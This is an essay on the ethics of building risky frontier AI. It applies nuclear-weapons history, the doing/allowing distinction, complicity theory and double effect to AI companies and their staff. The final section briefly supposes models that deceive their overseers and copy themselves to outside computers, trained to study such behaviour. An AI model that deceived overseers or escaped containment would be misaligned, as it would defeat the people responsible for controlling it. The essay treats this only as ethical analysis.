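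The Soviet Union had suspended its tests that spring and the paper attacked American claims about "clean" bombs, so publishing it took less courage than it might seem. The break came when Khrushchev planned a new series of very large tests and Sakharov told him that not all of them were necessary. Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. He said scientists should design the weapons and leave their use to the leadership, which was much what Teller had told American scientists.

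Sakharov stayed in the programme. In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb that he had helped design and that, by his own figures, would harm half a million people. Staying also gave him influence. When talks on a test ban stalled over how to inspect suspicious underground tremors, he urged the leadership to ban tests everywhere except underground. Von Hippel records that this time they listened, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty in 1963. In 1968 Sakharov circulated an essay calling for disarmament and intellectual freedom, and the authorities removed him from secret work.

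These three careers suggest that a few people could refuse at some times. Kapitsa had a worldwide reputation, and Stalin seems to have given him some protection. Landau was famous too, but he had already been in prison, and he waited until Stalin was dead before refusing. A younger and less famous physicist could only hope to avoid recruitment or do no more than he had to. So we can infer little about a Soviet scientist's beliefs from his work on the bomb, while an American who did the same work had usually chosen it.

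### What restraint would have cost

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He starts with the actual history, in which the United States exploded its first superbomb, a ten-megaton device, in November 1952. The Soviets tested a weapon in August 1953 that used some fusion but yielded only a few hundred kilotons, and they exploded a true superbomb in November 1955.

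York then assumes that the United States holds back and the Soviets do not. The Soviets still carry out their August 1953 test, but the United States has not fallen behind, because it already has an ordinary atomic bomb of 500 kilotons, which it did in fact test in 1952. The Soviet test alarms Washington into a crash programme, with better computers and wider support than the 1950 programme had. The new programme produces an American superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In the worst plausible case, the Soviets still test their own superbomb in November 1955. The two countries are then months apart at most, and the United States has more factories and a large stock of atomic bombs.

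York thinks it more likely that the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958. They had learned from the American explosion of 1952 that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues to that design. Without the explosion, they would have had less reason to look for it. The delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, could agree to do without superbombs. York puts the chance of such an agreement at much less than even, but thinks the chance was worth a small risk.

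Sakharov gave the most damaging reply in his memoirs. He believed that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do, that nothing would have dissuaded them, and that they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness to exploit. He also recalled that Soviet scientists collected snow to look for traces of the 1952 explosion, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain. If he was right, York was wrong about the fallout, though the Soviets would still have known from the size of the explosion that there was something to find.

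York's timetable also assumes that a crash programme begun in 1953 would have found the key idea within about two and a half years. That is plausible if the idea followed naturally from earlier work, as Teller held. If it came from a series of accidents, as Bethe described, the Americans might have taken much longer, and in the worst case only the Soviets would have had the superbomb for some years. York replies that even then America's atomic bombs would have kept the country safe. He is probably right about the military balance, but he does not measure the effect on frightened allies, which was part of Dean's case.

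York also knew how the race had turned out, whereas the commissioners had little intelligence to go on in 1949 when they told Truman that the Soviets could probably develop a Super about as fast as the Americans. Galison and Bernstein call Truman's decision "virtually inevitable", given his own inclinations, public opinion and his trust in Acheson. Those factors explain the decision but do not show that the alternative would have been a disaster. Truman did not need hindsight to consider York's main point, that atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation, because the committee had already made it to him.

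Sakharov and York disagree less than they appear to. York already assumes in his calculation that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint, so Stalin's contempt for it would not by itself have made holding back dangerous. Sakharov's objection is to the hope of a ban, and it is strongest for the period when Stalin was alive. Stalin died in March 1953, more than two years before the Soviet Union had a superbomb.

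## Whether building counts as doing harm or allowing it

A developer may be right that taking part lowers the risk of catastrophe and still be wrong to take part. In *Killing and Letting Die*, the philosopher Philippa Foot imagines people hurrying in a jeep to save five people from the tide. In one version, they hear that a man elsewhere also needs rescuing, and they leave him to die because they have no time to spare. In the other, he is trapped on the narrow road ahead, in no danger except from them, and they can reach the five only by driving over him. One man dies and five live in both versions, yet most people think the rescuers may leave him to die in the first case but may not run him over in the second.

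People who react this way think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If they are right, and building dangerous AI counts as doing harm, a small net reduction in risk will not justify it. If we ignore the racing effect, the careful developer in the break-even model, which has a one in four chance of winning the race, cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 25 to 22.5 percent. By sometimes beating its rivals, it removes 6.25 percentage points of the risk they would have created, but its own systems add 3.75 points. That is the same proportion as killing three people to prevent five killings, and anyone who would not run over one man to save five should hesitate to do it.

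### Three accounts of the distinction

Foot looks at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence, or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop a sequence that is independent of them, or if they remove an obstacle that was holding it back. The rescuers who drive over the man start a fatal sequence, while those who leave him allow one to continue. Foot thinks this matters because our right not to be interfered with is generally stronger than our right to be helped.

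Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argues that we do harm if our most direct contribution to it is an action, and allow harm if it is a failure to act. He makes one exception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes. You are on a train to save some drowning people, and you see a man tied to the track. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach the drowning people. Quinn holds that you kill the man even though you do nothing, because the train is serving your purpose. A company that learned its model was dangerous and left it running for the revenue would be in much the same position.

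Fiona Woollard distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by asking what belongs to whom. In an example from her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a man jumps from a burning building towards a safety net, and you move the net to save your wife, who is trapped in another building. You do him harm if the net is his, but only allow him to come to harm if it is yours. Woollard thinks that doing harm imposes on what belongs to someone else, including their body, whereas a duty to leave your own net in place would impose on you. She argues that our bodies and belongings are really ours only if we have some protection against both kinds of imposition.

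### The case against the distinction

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, deny that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters in itself. James Rachels argued for this in 1975 with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, although he only lets the boy die. Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that when a killing is worse, something else explains why.

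Foot answers that Jones had a duty to save the boy and nothing outweighed it, so both men failed in a duty and there is no reason to expect either failure to be worse. The difference appears only when something, such as five people drowning, outweighs the duty to help but not the duty to refrain from harm. Quinn similarly thinks the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad an unjustified one is. The police need less reason than your neighbours to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an unjustified break-in by a neighbour.

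Shelly Kagan also attacks the distinction, but he rejects Rachels's inference, because a factor can matter in some settings and not in others. He objects instead that every account of the distinction either sorts cases wrongly or makes it morally uninteresting. Suppose we say that a person does harm if the harm would not have happened had that person never existed. A king refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test implies that the king killed him, when clearly the king only let him die.

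Quinn and Woollard have given the best answer to Kagan by explaining why the distinction between doing and allowing harm should matter. Quinn argued that if others may injure you whenever they stand to gain more than you lose, your body belongs to the community rather than to you. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that giving priority to some other set of rights, such as those over the upper half of the body, would also leave you some say over your body. Woollard's idea of imposition is meant to answer this objection. These arguments don't settle every odd case, but they give us a reason to keep the distinction while philosophers argue over exactly where to draw it.

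If Rachels is right that allowing harm is in itself as bad as doing it, the careful developer needs only its 2.5-point reduction in risk to justify building. But someone who abstains when they could have lowered the risk by that much is then as much at fault as someone who raises it by the same amount.

### Training, publishing, declining and failing to warn

If a company trains and releases a more capable model, and the model causes a catastrophe, the company has done harm on all three accounts, even if nobody there wanted anyone to die. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagines a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a patient who can't be moved. His death would be a mere side effect, and she still thinks the hospital may not make the gas. The AI case is complicated by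 the fact that a system out of control would be taking steps of its own. Woollard has argued that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to people who design machines depends partly on conventions that society has yet to establish.

Publishing a method for making models more capable is harder to classify, because it does no damage until other people use it. Publication removes an obstacle to that use. Foot treats removing an obstacle as a way of allowing harm, but on Quinn's account publishing is doing harm, because the researcher's most direct contribution is an action. For Jeff McMahan, the answer depends on who provided the obstacle and whether it needs their continued effort. A company that stops keeping its own discovery secret withdraws a protection that it alone provided, so by his test it only allows harm. That seems too lenient, because without the company's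 discovery there would have been no secret to keep. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland offer the view that suits publication best. They put enabling harm in a category between doing and allowing it, and think we should give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it.

Declining to build allows harm at most. Foot considers a tyrant who will torture five people unless we torture one. We need not comply, because otherwise anyone could make it our duty to do something terrible by threatening to do something worse. By the same reasoning, careful engineers do not have a duty to build just because a careless company says it will. But Foot adds that we also have a very strict duty to prevent other people from inflicting injury, so engineers who decline to build may still have a duty to make some effort to stop the careless company.

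Failing to warn usually counts as allowing too, but it is worse when you created the danger. Suppose you put poison in a teapot this morning, and this afternoon you can either warn the man who is about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nathan Hanna judges that you must warn the man, although you should normally save the larger number. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model it has already released therefore has a stronger duty to warn people than an outside researcher who finds the same flaw.

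### Steering a threat already under way

Careful developers might say that the danger already exists and they are only steering it. Most people think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. Foot's explanation is that the bystander diverts a fatal sequence of events rather than starting a new one. We may divert a flood towards an area where fewer people would drown, but we may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people than the flood.

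A new frontier AI company creates a new threat, because its models would not exist without it and its rivals' models remain after it enters. This is true even if its models are safer than its rivals' and it hopes to overtake them. The defence that one is only acting on a threat other people created better fits some safety researchers, such as one who joins a company already training a dangerous model and persuades it to fix the model before release. Her defence weakens to the extent that her work also makes the model more capable.

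An established company that can stop training differs from the trolley's driver, to whom it might compare itself. The driver has no brakes and will kill somebody whichever track he takes, so he should kill as few people as possible. The company does not have to choose between two harms that it would itself cause, because it can stop.

Having rivals does not turn doing harm into allowing it either. In an example of Howard-Snyder's, an assassin called Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits across the street to shoot him if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died anyway, but Sassan plainly killed him. Jonathan Bennett proposed that people do harm only if most of the ways they could have behaved would have avoided it, and by that test Sassan merely lets Victor die. Woollard traces the error to the assumption that people who do harm must make the difference to whether it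 happens. That assumption is false, so a developer whose model causes a catastrophe has done harm even if a rival's model would have caused one a week later.

### When the harm may never come

A developer's models may never hurt anyone, but uncertainty does not turn doing harm into allowing it. Someone who poisons a man's meals has killed him if he dies, even if the man had a 20 percent chance of surviving. If the man survives, the poisoner has still created a danger rather than left an existing one in place, so the distinction between doing and allowing applies to risk as well as to harm.

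The trouble is that everybody creates dangers. *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs*, a forum post by TFD, and the discussion below it use the example of driving. People drive knowing that they might kill someone, and nobody treats that as forbidden killing. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill extend the problem to the distant future. Anything we do now may lead to harm then, so if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we should apparently do as little as possible. A workable rule must exempt risks that are tiny or that nobody could foresee. Frontier AI developers can't use that exemption, because they have publicly estimated their risk and it is large. With about 8 billion people alive, a 3.75 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected 300 million deaths.

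### Is there an absolute line?

Some people think building a machine that may kill everyone is forbidden, whatever good it might do. In an exchange on an AI safety forum, a critic of Anthropic argued that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. A defender of plans like Anthropic's replied that Bob normally lives if you don't kill him, whereas everyone may die even if you don't build the technology, because somebody else may build it. The defender instead compared the company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The critic answered that surgeons may not operate on people without their consent.

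The critic and the defender disagreed less than it seemed. The critic accepted that every rule has exceptions in extraordinary circumstances, and defended firm rules by arguing that people are bad at predicting consequences. The defender agreed that building frontier AI would be highly reckless for a company that could eliminate the risk by stopping.

In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander tries to work out where such lines come from. His best candidate is a rule against doing what would be bad if everyone did it, unless so many people already break the rule that keeping it means losing to them. He concludes that people who support the more responsible AI companies cross no line, because the norm against supporting AI companies has already collapsed. But he notes that the same reasoning would let someone take a job as a concentration camp guard to be 90 percent as brutal as the average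 guard. This is a serious objection to his rule, because the guard would be brutalising prisoners himself, even if the norm had collapsed among other guards.

TFD thinks that such a line binds only people who believe their work is likely to cause great harm, so an engineer who sincerely thinks the risk is negligible does not cross it, but a colleague who puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent might. Carlsmith, whose own estimate is in double digits, acknowledges that work can have good effects and still be impermissible. He believes that some safety work at AI companies is both beneficial and permissible, but does not argue for this in detail. A contributor to *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, another forum thread, doubts that most people would be placated by hearing that other companies were already putting their lives at risk. This is probably true, but it is a guess about public opinion.

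Building may still count as doing harm despite the defender's reply, because Victor too would have died anyway. But the reply does identify a real difference from the jeep case. The rescuers in the jeep kill one man to benefit others, while a catastrophe would fall on the same people whose risk the developer hopes to reduce. Foot accepts that such a difference can matter. She describes cave explorers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the exit, and thinks they may blast him out with dynamite if he would otherwise drown with them. She does not extend this permission to a version in which he would survive.

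Humanity's position depends on how likely the rivals are to cause a catastrophe. If the careful developer's system and a rival's would fail independently, then in the example with a 25 percent risk from rivals, the developer has a 5.3 percent chance of saving a world its rivals would have destroyed and a 2.8 percent chance of destroying one that would have survived. If the risk from rivals were 90 percent, those chances would be 19 percent and 0.4 percent. The reply that we may all die anyway is therefore strong for someone who thinks the rivals will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, but much weaker for someone who thinks they probably won't.

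## How much each contributor answers for what others do

A company that trains and releases a dangerous model may be doing harm, but most of its staff neither founded it nor decide what it releases. An engineer who improves the training code cannot cause or prevent a catastrophe by herself. Philosophers use theories of complicity to work out how much of the company's wrong she answers for. These theories apply only if the company is acting wrongly, because nobody is complicit in work that is permissible. This section therefore assumes that the company is wrongly exposing the world to a serious risk of catastrophe.

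### Joining a shared plan

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz considers people such as the buyer of a table made of rainforest wood, or someone who helps to design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system. Such people rarely make a difference individually. Kutz argues that anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is accountable for what the group does, whether or not their own part changed anything. If I buy the wine for our picnic and you buy the cheese, each of us can say that we had a picnic, because we each ran our errand for the sake of it. In the same way, employees who do their jobs as part of a company's project share in doing what the company does. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) sets out and criticises Kutz's view.

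Employees often say they only do their own job. Kutz imagines Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory gets its money from the US Defense Department. The military will probably use her work in weapons, but she says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only in light of the funder's goal, so she can't leave that goal out when she describes what she is doing.

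Pauer-Studer objects that this depends too much on Miriam's psychology, since some people rationalise so well that they feel no strain. She asks instead whether people's descriptions of their roles are coherent, given what their institution does. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted concentration camp officers for corruption and unauthorised killings. He could think of himself as an upright judge only by ignoring what the SS was for.

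AI developers do not exist to cause catastrophes, so their case is very different from Morgen's. But the test is useful for a safety researcher who says "I only make the models safer". Her description is coherent if the company sometimes delays or changes a release because of what she finds. If she keeps finding serious faults and the company always releases on schedule, her real job is to reassure people.

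Kutz's view also explains a case that theories tying responsibility to making a difference handle badly. *Complicity* (Bazargan-Forward 2017) describes a villain who asks criminals for donations to hire an assassin, and hundreds of them together give far more than he needs. No single donation makes a difference, yet we would not excuse the donors. Bazargan-Forward thinks they are liable because people answer for what others do on their behalf. In an AI company, that reasoning applies first to the founders and investors, who appoint others to act for them.

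Bazargan-Forward also denies that contributors are less liable when the harm depends on someone else's free choice. Someone who asks a friend to commit a murder, expecting a 60 percent chance that the friend will do it, is as liable for the death as someone who builds a killing machine that works 60 percent of the time. So a researcher who hands over a dangerous model, knowing that the executives will probably release it, cannot blame the release entirely on them.

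The weakness of Kutz's principle is that it determines who is accountable but not how accountable each person is. The head of model training and the person who runs payroll both take part in the company's project, but hardly anyone would blame them equally.

### Grading the contribution

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin developed a way of grading complicity with humanitarian work in mind. One of their cases is the Rwandan refugee camps of 1994, where aid organisations could not feed the refugees without also helping the perpetrators of the genocide who controlled the camps. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, hold that complicity requires an act that contributes to the wrong, or at least could. They then ask:

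- How essential is the contribution? Take all the ways the wrong could come about, weighted by probability, and find the share in which this person's act is necessary.
- How close is it to the wrong, or how many other choices and chances must come in between?
- Can anyone reverse it?
- Did the person act voluntarily, and did they know, or could and should they have known, that they were contributing to a wrong?
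- How far do they share the wrongdoer's purpose?

The first question covers every way the wrong could come about, so being easy to replace lowers a contributor's grade but doesn't bring it to zero. Lepora and Goodin point out that even if a firing squad's four bullets strike the heart at the same time, each marksman's shot would have been necessary had the other three guns jammed.

They also distinguish people who make a plan from people who only follow it. A scientist who helps to plan a nuclear bomb and one who does a technical job on it purely for pay are both complicit, but in very different roles.

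The essay *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes their assessment as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no responsibility, so both terms of the formula are zero. Someone who contributes knowingly is to blame even if they share none of the robbers' aims. But the formula cannot produce real totals. With responsibility and badness scored at 1 and an engineer's contribution at 0.01, her blame is 0.01 if she does not share the purpose at all and 1.01 if she shares it fully, about a hundred times as much. Whether purpose matters that much depends entirely on the units, and there is no obvious way to choose them, so it is better to treat the formula as a checklist.

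Someone with a high score has not necessarily acted wrongly overall. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of the book, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while saving more than a thousand Jews. Lepora and Goodin argue that complicit people have "a case to answer" and can sometimes answer it.

### Formal and material cooperation

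Catholic theologians have worked on the same problem for centuries. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant commits no grave sin if, for fear of dismissal, he carries the ladder his master will use to climb through a window and rape a woman. In the next century Alphonsus Liguori gave the theory of cooperation in wrongdoing its standard form. Cooperation is *formal* if the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, and it is then always wrong, however small the help. Otherwise it is *material*, and may be permissible for a good enough reason.

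Material cooperation needs a stronger reason if the wrong is grave, if the help is close to it or hard to replace, or if the example might lead other people astray. Many theologians treat it as no better than formal cooperation when it is *immediate*, meaning the person takes part in the wrongful act itself. Remote cooperation needs a much weaker reason. In December 2020 the Vatican's doctrinal office allowed Catholics who had no alternative to take Covid-19 vaccines that relied on cell lines from abortions decades earlier.

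Whether AI staff cooperate formally in a wrong, meaning that they share the wrongdoer's intention, depends on how we describe the wrong. If it is killing everyone, nobody at a developer cooperates formally, because nobody there wants that. But if it is building a system that might kill everyone, staff who want the company to build the system do cooperate formally, even though they hope it never does.

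### Knowing and wanting in the law

In June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a lawsuit in which Mexico accused American gun makers of aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. The Court had little doubt that the companies knew such sales took place. But it explained that under federal aiding-and-abetting law, a helper must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about" (FindLaw, 2025). The Court saw only "indifference" in selling through the usual channels while knowing that some unidentified dealers broke the law.

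New York punishes knowing help as a separate and lesser crime. Under the New York State Senate's *Criminal facilitation in the second degree*, people are guilty if they aid one of the gravest felonies while believing that they are probably helping someone who intends to commit it. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the helper wanted the crime to happen. Legal scholars still disagree about which standard should apply to accomplices in general. According to Bazargan-Forward, some require purpose, others think knowledge is enough, and others would let the answer vary with the crime.

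These rules do not make AI staff legal accomplices, because building a frontier model is not a crime. As a moral guide, though, New York's two grades seem better than the federal rule alone, which leaves out people who knowingly help but do not care about the outcome. Even the lesser grade fits AI imperfectly, because an employee who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent knows she is helping to impose that risk but does not think it probable that she is helping to cause a catastrophe.

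### Six people compared

Suppose six people have read and believe the same company's warnings. In the table, the wrong consists of exposing everyone to the risk.

| Person | Contribution and purpose | If joining the plan is enough | If contribution sets the grade | Formal or material cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Made the plan, can stop a release, and wants the company to build | Accountable for all that the company does | Commits the wrong herself, which is worse than complicity | Neither, because she is a principal wrongdoer |
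| Capabilities researcher | Works directly on the model, which nobody can easily recall after release; the company could replace him | Accountable, even if replaceable | Heavily to blame, but less if easily replaced | Formal if he wants the model built, otherwise immediate material |
| Safety researcher | Removes some dangers, but her methods also make the product sell and pay for the next model | Accountable, because her work is part of the project | To blame for the commercial help, though the good she does may justify it | Depends on whether she wants the company to build |
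| Policy employee | Never touches the model, but may help to pass or defeat a law that would restrain the company | Accountable, like Miriam | Little blame if she works for binding limits, much more if she helps to defeat them | Formal if she fights limits so that building can continue, otherwise material |
| Investor | A lead investor may be essential, while a buyer of a few traded shares almost never is; both want growth | Accountable if he invests to further the project | Anything from heavy to slight, depending on the stake | Formal if he pays in order to get the models built, otherwise material |
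| Customer | Pays a small fee that she can cancel, and wants the product rather than the plan | Connected to the wrong, but hardly a member of the group | Slight | Remote material, so an ordinary good reason is enough |

The capabilities researcher may belong nearer to the founder than the table suggests. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm contributes to whatever harm others do with it, while consultants who install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people commit the wrong together with the regime. Publishing a general training method is more like developing the algorithm, and training the model that the company is about to release is more like installing the database.

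The theories disagree most about safety researchers. Two such researchers, Anna and Ben, might do identical work on making models follow instructions, which makes the models both safer and easier to sell. Anna thinks the company should stop building frontier models, and she joined because it won't. Ben accepts the risk-reduction justification, so he wants the company to build them and stay ahead of its rivals.

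On Kutz's view, Anna and Ben are both accountable, and Anna's disapproval doesn't excuse her, just as Miriam's pacifism doesn't excuse Miriam. By Lepora and Goodin's factors, Anna and Ben contribute equally, but Ben is more to blame because he shares the company's purpose. The gap is much wider in Catholic terms, because Anna cooperates materially and may have a good enough reason, while Ben cooperates formally, which nothing can justify if building the technology is wrong.

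It seems harsh to count Ben's hope of reducing the risk against him. But he can reply that if the risk-reduction justification is sound, the company is doing nothing wrong, so he isn't cooperating in a wrong. His defence therefore depends on the company's. Anna's can succeed even if the company's fails, provided that her work prevents more harm than its commercial success adds. Her position is therefore safer for someone unsure about her employer. She can check whether she really holds it by asking whether she would be relieved or disappointed if the company stopped building frontier models tomorrow.

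### Whether to condemn people who work on AI

People who agree about the danger still disagree about how to treat those who add to it. In an exchange on an AI safety forum, one writer called for moral stigma against everyone who leads, funds or works in the industry, including safety staff. The writer argued that AI staff can't plead ignorance, and that nobody will take warnings of extinction seriously from people who won't condemn those responsible. The writer compared tobacco, which kills about 8 million people a year, with superintelligence, which could kill 8 billion, and argued that AI staff have a better reputation than tobacco staff only because campaigners have spent decades stigmatising tobacco.

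The expected harm is large even if catastrophe is unlikely. A 10 percent chance of killing 8 billion people within a decade amounts to an expected 80 million deaths a year, ten times as many as tobacco causes.

A capabilities researcher at Anthropic replied that most AI staff do not believe their work is that harmful, so the worst they can fairly be accused of is something like negligence or wilful ignorance. The researcher thought this could be a serious failing, but a common one that does not make a person evil. Others pointed out that most people never take jobs with so much power over everyone else, so the failing is less common than the researcher suggested.

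Both sides are partly right. Lepora and Goodin separate how bad a wrong is from how much each person is to blame for it, and the comparison with tobacco measures only how bad the wrong is. But the charge of negligence is too mild for people who know the risk. The Anthropic researcher believed that the work reduced the danger overall, and put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at about 25 percent. The researcher knew everything important, so if they are to blame, it is for going ahead at those odds.

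Condemnation might also lead staff to quit. Those who care what safety advocates think of them are the most likely to leave, and the people who remain may be less willing to object to a dangerous release. An alignment researcher at OpenAI said that being compared with Nazi officials did not encourage conversation with critics. But stigma could also slow the work by making capabilities researchers harder to hire. The participants relied mainly on analogies with other campaigns, such as the one for animal rights, and these cannot show which effect would be larger.

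Blanket stigma is hard to defend because the six people in the table differ so much. Critics would do better to condemn particular acts, such as breaking a safety commitment or hiding what one believes about the risk. The Anthropic researcher suggested something similar. Another participant proposed calling the work evil but not the person, which leaves that person room to change their mind.

### The duties of technologists

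Complicity concerns what people have contributed, but people may also have duties because of what they are able to do. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit from advanced technology. They define "technologists" as people with authority over how a technology is designed, funded, managed or deployed. This includes company leaders, investors and policymakers, but not engineers without such authority. On one view they discuss, states have the first duty to meet people's basic needs, and when states fail, the duty passes to whoever is most able to help. Technologists may also have to do more than their fair share when others do too little.

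Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write about sharing benefits and treat controlling risk separately, but their reasoning about capacity applies fairly well to risk too. If governments fail to restrain a dangerous race, the people best able to slow it acquire a stronger duty to try, even if they did little to start it. An investor with a board seat would then have a stronger duty than a researcher who has done more of the building.

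In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), Maurice Chiodo places duties on people with much less authority. He has taught ethics to mathematics students at Cambridge since 2016, and tells them that they create powerful tools and should think carefully about who they give them to. His course describes levels of engagement that rise from believing that mathematics raises no ethical issues, through speaking out to colleagues, to joining the people who make decisions and calling out other people's bad work. The first step in his method for a new project is to decide whether to begin it. A junior researcher at an AI company can't stop a release, but she can usually decide whether to begin a project herself, and she can tell her colleagues when she thinks the next one should not start.

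## Applying the doctrine of double effect

Hardly anyone at a frontier AI developer wants a catastrophe, and builders often treat this as part of their defence. The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to explain why not intending a harm might be a defence. It holds that people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee as a side effect, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose.

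Philosophers usually introduce the doctrine with two pilots fighting on the just side of a war. A tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will also kill the children in the hospital next door. A terror bomber sets out to kill the children because their deaths will frighten the enemy into surrendering. Both raids kill the same children and end the war equally soon. Most people think that the tactical bomber may go ahead if the factory matters enough, but that the terror bomber may not.

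### Truman's degree and the four conditions

In 1956 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed Oxford University's plan to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. She argued that he had ordered the killing of innocent people at Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a means of making Japan surrender, and that this was murder however many lives it saved. She was not a pacifist, and she did not call careful attacks on dockyards and munitions factories murder, even though she accepted that they were certain to kill some innocent people. She also denied that Truman had no choice, arguing that a bloody invasion seemed the only alternative mainly because the Allies had demanded unconditional surrender. Only three other people voted with her, according to The Tablet's *How Elizabeth Anscombe’s protest changed the course of moral philosophy*, and Truman received his degree on 20 June.

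Anscombe was drawing on a Catholic tradition that goes back to Thomas Aquinas's account of killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two standard versions of its conditions, which come to this:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person does not intend the harm.
3. The harm is not the means to the good.
4. The good is important enough to justify accepting the harm.

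Michael Walzer, who writes on the ethics of war, added in 1977 that people must try to reduce the harm, even if that means taking more risk themselves or giving up some of the benefit. A tactical bomber who could aim better by flying lower should do so, even though the enemy is then more likely to hit him.

An act must meet all of the doctrine's conditions, so a builder who says "we never meant any harm" has addressed only one. In the Catholic tradition, nothing can justify intentionally killing an innocent person. Many secular philosophers hold a weaker version, in which intended harm needs a stronger justification than harm that is a side effect.

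### Training a dangerous model in order to study it

Suppose a developer trains a model that it expects will be able to deceive its overseers and copy itself to outside computers. The developer wants to learn how such behaviour arises so that it can prevent it in later models. Training a model is not wrong in itself. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, explains that people intend whatever they choose as an end or as a means to it, and that their plan fails if this does not come about. The developer does not intend a catastrophe, because its plan does not fail if the model never hurts anyone.

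It is harder to say whether the developer is using harm as a means. The developer creates the dangerous capability on purpose, because it can't study the capability otherwise. But if it had a computer from which no model could escape, its researchers could still learn what they wanted to know. This suggests that the capability is the means and that the risk to everyone else is a side effect of keeping such a model somewhere it might get out.

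The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends a stricter view using a case that defenders of careful developers also cite, risky surgery on a dying patient. The surgeon does not intend to kill the patient, but she does intend to expose him to a lower risk of death than he already faces, because that is how she hopes to save him. By the same reasoning, a developer that claims to be replacing a larger risk with a smaller one imposes the smaller one intentionally. One can reply that the surgeon would gladly do the same operation without the risk, so she intends only the operation and accepts the risk as a side effect. But the operation is permissible under either description, so something else must justify it, such as the patient's consent, and the developer does not have the consent of the people it puts at risk.

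In his version of the doctrine, Warren Quinn asks whether we deliberately involve people in something for our own purposes, and whether they come to harm because of it. A developer who studies the model in a sealed laboratory involves nobody outside, but one who releases it to millions of users to find out how it goes wrong involves those users, because the developer learns from what happens to them. Quinn would not forbid the release outright, but he would require a larger benefit to justify it.

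### Four aims for the same model

A developer might train the same model for other reasons, such as safety research. That research requires only the model's capability, so the developer can call the risk a side effect as long as its researchers don't rely on outsiders being exposed to it.

The same is true if the aim is revenue. A company that builds for money neither intends the harm nor uses it, since customers pay for what the model can do and a catastrophe would kill them. The company fails on proportionality, because profit cannot justify a serious chance of killing everyone. If it says that it needs the revenue to fund safety research, the gain in safety has to justify the risk, and the company must show that it could not have raised the money less dangerously.

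If the aim is influence over regulation, whether the risk is a means or a side effect depends on why officials listen. If they listen because the company's engineers understand frontier models better than anyone in government, the influence comes from expertise and the risk is again a side effect. But if they listen because they are afraid of what the company could release next, the company is using the danger as a means, since it would lose its influence if officials learned that the model was harmless. It is still not using a catastrophe as a means, and intending to expose people to a risk of death is different from intending to kill them. Even so, the company has a reason to maintain the danger, which a safety researcher doesn't have.

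A developer might also want to alarm the public so that voters demand limits on AI, and could publish tests in which a contained model deceives its overseers. It would intend people to be afraid, but if the fear is justified, it has only told them something they needed to know. James Franck's committee similarly proposed in 1945 to demonstrate the atomic bomb on a barren island. If someone at the company instead released the model hoping it would kill a few hundred people and shock governments into acting, the plan would fail unless people died. That person would be using the victims just as the terror bomber uses the children, and under the traditional doctrine no number of lives saved later could justify it.

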